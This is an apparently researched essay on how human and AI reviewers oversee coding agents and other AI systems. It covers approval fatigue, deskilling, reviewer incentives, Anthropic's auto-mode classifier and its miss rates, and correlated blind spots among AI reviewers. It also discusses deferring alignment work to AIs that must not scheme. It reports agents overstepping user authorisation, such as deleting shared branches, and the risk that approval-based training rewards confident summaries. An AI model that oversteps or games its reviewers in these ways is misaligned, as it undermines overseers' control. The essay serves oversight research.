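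None of these people were reviewing work done by AI, and reading code is not much like scanning an image, so the size of the effect in code review is unknown. If the effect does carry over, reviewers will catch a smaller share of faults as agents improve and faults become rarer. Suppose an agent's fault rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the reviewers' detection rate falls from 60% to 30% as a result. In every 1,000 changes, reviewers go from catching 60 faults and missing 40 to catching three and missing seven. The company is still better off because fewer faults get through, but the reviewers contribute very little to that improvement. If the company also makes six times as many changes because the agent is better, 42 faults get through for every 40 that did before.

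### The hundredth prompt

Permission prompts also wear reviewers down through what psychologists call habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. Security researchers call this approval fatigue when the signal is a request for approval.

In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of permission systems for AI agents, only three of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action. Some reports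 involved both problems. Because the reports cover only cases where damage occurred, they cannot show how often approving without reading does harm.

However, fatigue may not fully explain why reviewers stop checking. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, and then saw prompts only when a rule required them. In a third group, a model reviewed the actions.

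The group with standing rules blocked less of the overreach, by 20.1 percentage points, even though its members saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, so the number of prompts can't be all that affects how carefully people check. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and users approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger. Yan's groups differed in several respects, so the experiment can't show whether this is the reason. It also simulated only one day, which is too short to reveal much about habits that form over months.

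Clicking "allow" a hundred times is weak evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Luhmann distinguishes trust from confidence, but a person who approves actions just to clear the screen may have neither, and may even distrust the agent.

### Loss of skill

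A reviewer who has stopped checking can start again only if they still know how. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automating the routine part of a job leaves a person to monitor a system that usually works and to take over when it fails in an unfamiliar way. This takes more skill than the routine work did, but the person gets less practice.

The best-known evidence involving AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in the bowel. The doctors then worked with the system on some days and without it on others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the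 three months after. The share in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The drop is large for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience, and perhaps too quick to be a loss of skill. They may instead have got used to the system pointing out polyps and searched less actively without it. The patients in the later group were also slightly younger, and more of them were men. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained. Zhou also points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified no other study with direct evidence of how doctors perform without AI after using it.

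A later trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI system. Among the experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before they had the AI and 27.2% after the researchers removed it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial used a different AI system and measure from the earlier study, and it removed the AI completely instead of alternating between examinations with and without it. It was also prospective and covered more examinations, so it considerably weakens the case for a general loss of skill, though its results are still consistent with a modest loss.

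In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the broadest claim about skill, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They reason that overseeing an agent takes critical judgement, knowledge of the task and awareness of what the agent is doing. Long use of automation weakens all three, and they count overseeing an agent as such use. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment.

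Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could feed back into the agents. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signals such as user approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next reviewer more likely to lapse, even if developers intend none of this. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and do not show that it has happened, though Yang and colleagues describe a similar mechanism in which evaluators reward confident closing language.

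One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often as one step in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The second point seems stronger, because a reviewer's experience with one version of a model may mislead them about the next. But neither point shows that skill declines, and the colonoscopy studies leave that in doubt.

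Reviewers' knowledge seems to matter. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the six participants who rated themselves beginners in the programming language resolved 16.7% of the silent faults, while the seven who rated themselves advanced resolved 57.1%, though these groups were small. Participants who used AI agents frequently were not detectably better or worse at finding faults than the others.

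### Targets, deadlines and blame

Reviewers do not control how many changes arrive, when they are due or how their manager measures their work. In the ten-person team, a reviewer who reads carefully finishes 24 changes a day, and everyone knows by the afternoon if that reviewer is holding up a release. A colleague who approves 150 looks six times as productive. Any faults that colleague lets through may not appear for weeks, by which time several people will have edited the same code.

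Suppose this pressure, from annoyed colleagues and a missed target, makes each careful read feel $20 more expensive to the reviewer, raising c from $30 to $50. A reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss now benefits from checking only if more than 41.7% of changes are faulty. The company's loss from a fault has not changed.

Reviewers may check less when their employer gives them less time for each decision. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions came with fewer hours per application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, because the examiners had become more senior.

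Mitchell and colleagues list productivity targets among the things that discourage scrutiny, and they warn against giving oversight to someone who benefits when the work is approved. A developer who has to approve an agent's code to meet their own deadline is in that position. Workers can also feel this pressure without a manager applying it. One user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that people who did not use AI tools would fall behind those who did.

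A company might try to correct this by holding reviewers responsible for every fault they approve. They would then bear more of the loss and have a reason to read more. But they could also become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone", people who take the blame for a system they have little control over. The ten reviewers would still have time to read only 240 changes a day, and they could hold back the other 760 only if their manager accepted the delay.

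## What records of AI use show about checking

The experiments with coding agents and permission prompts lasted a few hours at most, and the participants knew they were in a study. Records of ordinary use cover months of real work, so they can show whether people check less as they gain experience. But they seldom include an independent judgement of whether the work was sound, so it is hard to tell whether checking less is a lapse or a sensible way to save effort.

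### Automatic approval and interruptions

The largest body of records comes from Anthropic. At the time of its study, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve each action, but users could switch on full automatic approval instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

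Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic counted interruptions by turn, which is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. The switch to automatic approval accounts for part of this rise, because someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing the next one, while someone who has turned off the prompts has to interrupt it.

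The longest turns also grew longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, so the company doubts that better models alone explain it. It suggests that heavy users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks.

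These figures may exaggerate how much any one person changes. The comparison by experience covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic published it in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Every new user also began with the prompts switched on, and some may just have taken a while to find the setting they preferred.

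Switching on automatic approval is a decision that the software can record. In Luhmann's terms, it begins as trust but may turn into confidence if the user leaves the setting on for months. People who keep the approval prompts and approve nearly all of them never make such a decision.

### Prompts that people almost always approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. The company attributed this to approval fatigue and built an automatic approval system in response. Its later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the share at 97%. The two figures may cover different users, so they do not establish that the share rose.

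Neither figure shows by itself that reviewers are careless. If one command in 100 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. A reviewer who approved 93% would refuse seven in 100 and could still approve the one that deserved refusal. The contrast with plans is more informative, because users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They evidently read some of what the agent shows them, although a plan gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject it over a preference rather than a fault.

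Planting a fault is a more direct test of what users catch when prompted for permission. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start. Anthropic also published the result in support of a product decision. Still, if the detection rate in real work is close to 13.6%, the prompts protect users very little.

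### Reviewers of public code

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied public review records from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. The records covered 11,429 reviews submitted over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten changes proposed by coding agents. The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. It rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last tenth, while requests for changes fell by half and comments on the code fell by 22%.

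Yu and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that better agents explain these findings. Approval was much more closely related to the reviewer's own experience than to the date. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes also fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. They think habituation under a growing workload fits best, because reviewers who had only come to think better of the agents would approve more often but inspect as closely as before.

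However, comments are a poor measure of how closely reviewers read, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems will write fewer comments even when reading just as carefully. The researchers had no measure of the code's quality, and they accept that approving more would be rational if the agents had improved. While 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so.

### Careful about code, less careful about actions

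Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked developers directly about their habits. In August and September 2026 they recruited users of coding agents through social media, referrals and Prolific, a platform that pays research participants. They received 583 submissions and kept 203. They first removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicated or otherwise unusable, then 251 that had taken less than 13 minutes, and finally seven after inspecting suspicious answers by hand. All 251 fast responses came through social media and referrals. The time cutoff may have excluded some honest people who answer quickly, but the main results pointed the same way in both groups.

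About half the respondents, 105 of 202, said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 64 (61%) said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 67% among the other 97 respondents, but chance could easily produce this difference. The survey asked about seven types of action. Respondents were most likely to say they often approved internet or outside service use without close review (36%), and 21% said the same about letting the agent read passwords and other sensitive files.

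An agent's actions may leave no trace in the code. If it reads a file of passwords while fixing a bug, someone who studies every line of the fix won't see that it did. A developer can therefore verify the code while still relying on the agent to have acted properly in producing it. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did. But people who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were also less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

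Respondents who knew about the dangers reported less careful review. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more, and the difference remained. The survey can't show whether the awareness or the approval habits came first, and the unaware group had only 46 people. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action.

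All of this is self-reported. People may mean different things by "often" and "sometimes", and they cannot report a fault they never noticed. The researchers also point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be reasonable, so the 61% is not a count of mistakes.

### Doctors, researchers and caseworkers

Outside software, some of the evidence concerns only what people say they would do. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested a system that drafts literature reviews and makes the researcher approve its output at set points. After about 15 minutes with it, 22 of 63 participants gave a four or five out of five for trusting its summaries and reports without additional human checking, and 19 gave a one or two. Nobody completed a full review, so some of the 22 might have checked anyway.

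People can also follow AI advice that they say they trust less. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them nurses, reported less trust in the AI's incorrect recommendations but accepted half of them. Few researchers collect the data needed to notice such gaps. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, found that only 40% of studies measured clinicians' actions and only 11% measured actions, attitudes and performance together.

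Hospitals have logs of what doctors change in notes drafted by AI "scribes", which listen to a consultation and write it up. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis, for two months in 2024. In the 960 notes with editing records, the physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. In a separate check of 356 drafts, the physicians judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

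If the 143 untouched notes had contained serious errors at the same rate, about eight patients would have had a dangerous mistake in their record. But the untouched notes may have needed no changes. Physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they checked, so they could have read every note carefully and still left far more than 14.9% unchanged. To find out, someone would have to look for errors in the untouched notes.

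Other hospital logs have similar gaps. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compared AI drafts with finished notes from 207 clinicians. Four clinicians accepted drafts with almost no change, and 28 made very large changes. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) found that emergency clinicians spent about as long editing AI-drafted notes as they spent on their conventional ones. However, the timer stopped after 60 seconds without a keystroke or mouse movement, so it could have missed time that clinicians spent reading.

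Overriding an AI more often doesn't necessarily improve oversight. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images before seeing an AI's recommendation, which differed from their diagnosis in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the recommendation in 395 of these cases. Their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted it, but only 31.7% of those where they rejected it. Rejecting more of the recommendations would probably have led to more wrong diagnoses.

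Human judgement added more in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in which child-protection workers used an algorithm that predicts risk. The algorithm made workers less likely to investigate Black children, particularly those it scored as low risk. The workers prevented some of the extra surveillance that the algorithm alone would have caused for other groups, including Hispanic children. Reliance also does not always grow with time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2018 study by Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

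### Complacency or skilled supervision

The records from coding agents fit two readings. People may grow complacent and stop looking, or they may move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when it goes wrong. Anthropic favours the second reading. It regards the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, and it advises against rules that would require a person to approve every action.

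Some evidence supports this view. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Skill also seems to help when work goes wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions. Among the sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success in 15% and novices in 4%. But these were experts in the task, not necessarily people with long experience of the agent. A model judged their expertise partly by whether they corrected the agent, so the comparison is somewhat circular. "Verified" meant signs such as passed tests or saved work, which can be present even when the work has an unnoticed fault.

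Other evidence points towards complacency. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents more freedom often also approved more of their work without close review. They did not make greater use of any safeguard the study asked about, such as restricting the agents' access or keeping logs, as one might expect if they were supervising in a different way. They could still have compensated by watching their agents more closely, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether people who do so catch more problems.

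Records from outside the company show that users intervene often, but faults still get through. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions in the collection that Yang and colleagues used for their work reports. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted or pushed back on about half of all turns, and they objected about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code. Yet code from the sessions where the agent wrote virtually all of it introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. An automated scanner counted the weaknesses, and the projects may have differed in other ways. Still, this is the pattern to expect if users object to visible faults, such as a broken button, but overlook security weaknesses.

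What would decide between the readings is whether interruptions fall on the steps that contain faults. The interruption rate, i, combines two quantities:

i = p × d + (1 − p) × s

A user's interruption rate depends on how many turns contain a fault and how often the user interrupts faulty turns and sound ones. Suppose 50 turns in every 1,000 contain a fault. A new user who interrupts 25 faulty turns and 25 sound ones has an interruption rate of 5%. An experienced user who interrupts 10 faulty turns and 80 sound ones has a rate of 9%. The rate has almost doubled, as in Anthropic's data, while the share of faults caught has fallen from 50% to 20%. With other numbers, the same rise could accompany a large improvement in the share caught.

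The reasons people give for interrupting an agent do not establish how closely they check its work. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude sorted the interruptions into these groups, and Anthropic could not read the underlying sessions for privacy reasons. Its logs also cannot show whether users are paying attention. A user who lets the agent run for 40 minutes may be following every step or doing something else, and a colleague may check the finished code later, outside Anthropic's view.

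In a proper test, independent examiners would look for faults in a random sample of sessions, including uninterrupted ones, without knowing where the user had stepped in. They would also count corrections made after a turn had ended but before the fault did any harm. Following the same users over time, on tasks of similar difficulty, would separate a change in habits from a change in who uses the product. Watching could miss most faults and still be an improvement. If people refuse only 13.6% of dangerous commands at a prompt, a supervisor who catches a third of them in time does much better.

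The answer may differ by type of fault. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A user watching an agent build the wrong feature may have several minutes to notice, but a command that deletes a database may finish before the user has read it. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

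## When the reviewer is another AI

Anthropic found that users accept 93% of permission prompts, so it built an auto mode for Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block) takes over most of the user's approvals. The agent's actions are still checked, but users can judge the classifier only by what Anthropic publishes about it.

### A classifier in place of the user

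In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit code inside the project without going through the classifier, because the user can inspect and undo those edits later. The classifier checks riskier actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages. A quick first pass leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second pass reasons about the same material and decides. The agent receives the reason for any refusal and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. Auto mode prompts the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session.

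The classifier reads the user's requests and the agent's commands. Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations because a persuasive one might lead to a bad decision, so the classifier never receives the fluent prose that reassures people. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool output in tests, the classifier did worse on dangerous actions.

Anthropic measured how often the classifier blocks harmless actions and how often it allows dangerous ones. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. It allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user had authorised. In a typical case, a user asks an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of the code, and the agent starts deleting the copies on a shared server.

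The classifier missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions, or about nine, which is too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. By Wilson's method, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. If a company's agents attempted 100 overreaching actions a year, the test would be consistent with anywhere from nine to 30 of them getting through. Anthropic knows much more precisely how often the classifier blocks harmless actions, for which the same method gives an interval of 0.3% to 0.5%.

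The interval accounts only for chance. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they include no overreach that everybody missed. It also used them to tune the first pass and compare designs, so the result may be better than it would be on new cases. A larger test of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data gave a miss rate of 5.7%, but artificial attempts may be easier to recognise than a real agent's overreach.

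In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) has not asked it to overwrite the code's shared history. Users who approve actions themselves know what they meant, but the classifier has to infer it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

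People who approve actions without reading the prompt lose that advantage. Testers hired by Anthropic refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands the company planted, while the classifier blocked about 83% of the overreaching actions in a separate test. The tests used different commands, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is wide. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off permission checks, and arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action carefully. It has since made auto mode the default, so it now reaches both kinds of user.

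These users now rely on Anthropic's test set, its rules and its candour. Anthropic drew the tests from the work of its own employees, whose projects and habits may differ from the users'. The rules include more than 20 default descriptions of what to block, such as mass deletion or sending internal data outside. Users can edit them, but anyone who never opens the settings accepts Anthropic's judgment of what is dangerous. Anthropic published the 17% and called it "the honest number" when it could have featured the 5.7%, which is some evidence that it reports bad news. But outsiders cannot repeat the tests on its internal data, and Anthropic makes both the agent and the classifier it is grading.

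Relying on an AI reviewer can be better justified than habitually clicking "allow", because the reviewer's miss rate has been measured, if only roughly. But the published figures are for a classifier running on Sonnet 4.6 and may not hold for a successor.

### How Anthropic reviews its own code

Auto mode lets an agent edit project files freely, so code review has to catch any faults later. On the team that makes Claude Code, AI also does most of the review. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, Osmani and Lunt, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. According to *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), an agent that people instruct through Slack lands 65% of the team's product changes.

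Before anyone proposes a change, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the code without seeing the first agent's conversation. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, others vote on whether each reported bug is real, and a separate review covers security. Unresolved findings block the change. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a critique by the pseudonymous developer paddo (2026), some parts of the code always need a person, including billing and the software that installs updates. The team releases each change gradually, starting with Anthropic's own staff, so it can withdraw the change quickly if something breaks.

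The team wants most changes to involve no more than one person, who may be the author. It tracks how often it has to undo changes and how often incidents occur, because it believes a rise in either would mean the human work had only moved from reviewing to repairing. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to undo fell by more than 40%.

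That is encouraging, though reverts are a coarse measure. If the number of changes exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by 40%, the team would still revert 20% more changes than before (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). September's changes had also had less time to cause trouble when the team published its figures in mid-October. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and the team deals with some faults by adding a further fix or switching off a feature, which may not count as a revert. So AI review did not lead to a visible wave of failures, but the revert rate doesn't show how many faults remain in the code.

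Anthropic did at least make some of these changes deliberately. According to *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, once the company had gained confidence in Claude's risk assessments, it let teams approve their own launches if Claude rated the risk low enough. Unlike the reviewer who gradually stops reading, the company can say when and why it stopped requiring a second opinion, and it can reverse the decision.

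Anthropic's customers can adopt parts of this process. The company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduced a paid version of the reviewer it runs on nearly every change. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Code Review*, the findings neither approve nor block a change, so approval still depends on the customer's own rules. In November 2026, Smith's *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* reported the launch of another set of reviewing agents.

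### The case against reading every line

*The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) withdraws Osmani's advice from two years earlier that developers should review every line of code an AI writes. Osmani argues that every change still needs some review and a person responsible for the decision to ship it, but that reading each line carefully is now just one way to review code, and sometimes not the best. Osmani discloses helping to build a coding tool.

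Running software can reveal faults that reading its code does not. In a retrospective analysis of the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic estimated that an AI reviewer checking each change would have caught about one in three. Osmani infers that most of those bugs got past careful people who had looked at the code, because code that fails in use often looks fine on the page. The developer Simon Willison likewise thinks that looking over every line was never the most effective way to validate a change. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends tests that exercise the whole program, tests that check a general rule against many inputs, and tests that compare the behaviour of two versions.

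Engineers could certify older code generators, but a language model doesn't reliably give the same answer twice. Osmani concludes that trust has to come from the checks around the model. How soon a team can stop reading the code depends on how hard it is to check unread code and to undo a failure that the checks miss. On this view, a team that can withdraw a faulty web page in a minute could stop long before a team that makes pacemakers.

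This is a strong case against reading as a ritual, but the evidence for replacing it with automated review is weaker. Automated review misses two-thirds of the incident bugs. Osmani also reports that Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect, but that figure measures false alarms, not missed bugs.

Several objections concern what review does besides finding bugs. Osmani cites a 2013 Microsoft study in which only 14% of 570 review comments were about defects. The rest taught colleagues, shared context or suggested better approaches. In a passage Willison quotes, the programmer Armin Ronacher argues that the effort of reading and discussing one another's code kept people's understanding of a system consistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team says nobody keeps a complete picture of its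 code. If so, the people who approve the riskiest changes may know less about the affected code than their predecessors did.

More rounds of AI review do not always produce better code. One code change at Anthropic went through more than 50 rounds overnight, and the team now stops the reviewer after three and asks the author to rethink. The critic paddo had no such limit and suspected that some of the bugs found in later rounds came from earlier fixes. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent wrote code for a set of programming tasks, another reviewed it and a third corrected it. The reviewers raised legitimate issues, but the average score did not change significantly.

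It can also be hard to confirm that a person owned each decision, as Osmani requires. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the records of a London start-up where Manji is the technical lead. Of 263 changes merged under a rule requiring approval from someone other than the change's author, 71 had only an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

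### When reviewers share blind spots

The main complaint in paddo's critique is that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, the second also misses 10% of what the first missed, and only 1% of faults get past both. If they have exactly the same blind spots, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and 10% get through. In general:

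share missed by both = (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂′)

where d₁ is the first reviewer's detection rate and d₂′ is the share of the remaining faults that the second reviewer catches. If a reviewer who catches 90% of faults overall catches only half of those that the first reviewer missed, 5% get through. That is five times as many as the assumption of independence predicts.

The relevant measure is therefore the second reviewer's detection rate on faults that everyone else missed, not its usual detection rate. Anthropic's retrospective analysis comes close to measuring this, since the incident bugs had all passed the checks then in use. By that estimate, d₂′ for AI review is about a third.

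Adding more copies of Claude to a review has limited benefit. Because their answers vary, one of several agents searching for bugs in parallel may notice a bug that the others overlooked, but a bug that every copy overlooks stays undetected. If the agents then vote on which reported bugs are real, the vote filters out false alarms, but it may also reject a real bug that only one agent understood.

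Some of this overlap appears in paddo's own tests. One Claude model failed the same two tests on a task in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 did not follow the same instruction in all four runs. On one task, no model from any company succeeded.

In working logs from September and October 2026, paddo found 51 reviews in which a model from another company examined a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the other model found at least one serious bug that Claude then confirmed. As paddo acknowledges, the numbers are rough. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and some may have entered the code after Claude's review. There was also no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. The logs are a good reason to try a second model, but they do not establish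 how much of the benefit came from using a different one.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap on a much larger scale, using several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

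Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, having the same maker raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by about two percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than five. A reviewer model from another company may therefore be less independent than it appears, especially if both models are among the best available.

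These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure the share of faults that two reviewers would both miss. Kim and colleagues also tested models grading other models. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as correct. Graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from their own company. An AI code reviewer might also approve a mistake that it would have made itself, though the study did not test code review.

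Newer evidence from law supports this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model, which scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so when the vote was wrong, it had usually overruled at least one correct model.

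Code reviewers can often test an objection, while voters on a legal question cannot. A lone reviewer who claims that a refund will go through twice can write a test that makes it happen, which settles the matter whatever the other reviewers think. Diversity among reviewers is most useful where someone can test their objections. The testing is necessary because about one in four of the findings from paddo's second models were wrong. At Manji's company, both engineers said that their reviews mattered when they compared a change with something outside the changed lines. Two reviewers with different information may share fewer blind spots than two with the same information.

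### Work that nobody can check

Some of the work that AI companies hope to automate has no such test. The most important example is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Advanced AI could speed up the development of still more capable AI, and human researchers may not keep up if safety work still depends on them. People could have AI do the safety research too, but they would then need a way to tell whether that research is right.

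Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate is "number-go-up" work, where success means improving a clear measurement, such as a benchmark score. In "normal science", researchers can run experiments, test predictions and check proofs. In conceptual research, they mostly have to judge whether an argument is right by thinking about it, as in philosophy or forecasting the distant future. Carlsmith believes people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one with conceptual work. Much alignment research is experimental, but some is conceptual.

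Carlsmith also separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. When people cannot judge the work, they can study how the AI behaves on tasks they can check and try to predict how it will behave on the rest. This resembles the move from checking to trust in a system, except that people study the system first. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental research first and using it to improve evaluation methods before relying on AI for the conceptual research. Human researchers could keep supervising throughout.

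A bigger step is to let AI systems do nearly all the work of building safer successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Ryan Greenblatt calls this deferring to AIs and sets out conditions for it in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. The systems must not scheme, meaning secretly work against the people who rely on them. They must pursue people's interests competently even on long, messy tasks whose results nobody can check. They also need wisdom, including sound judgement where they get little or no feedback. And they should be only slightly more capable than the job requires, because less capable systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme.

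These systems could be imperfect as long as they were good enough to make their successors more aligned and wiser, because each generation could then correct the faults of the last. Greenblatt calls this a "Basin of Good Deference" and is fairly confident that something like it exists, but much less sure how it works or how easily people could reach it. People could also defer on some tasks while keeping others, such as strategy, for themselves. Even if people deferred fully, the systems should remain open to correction by some group of people, who would keep control of long-term choices about values.

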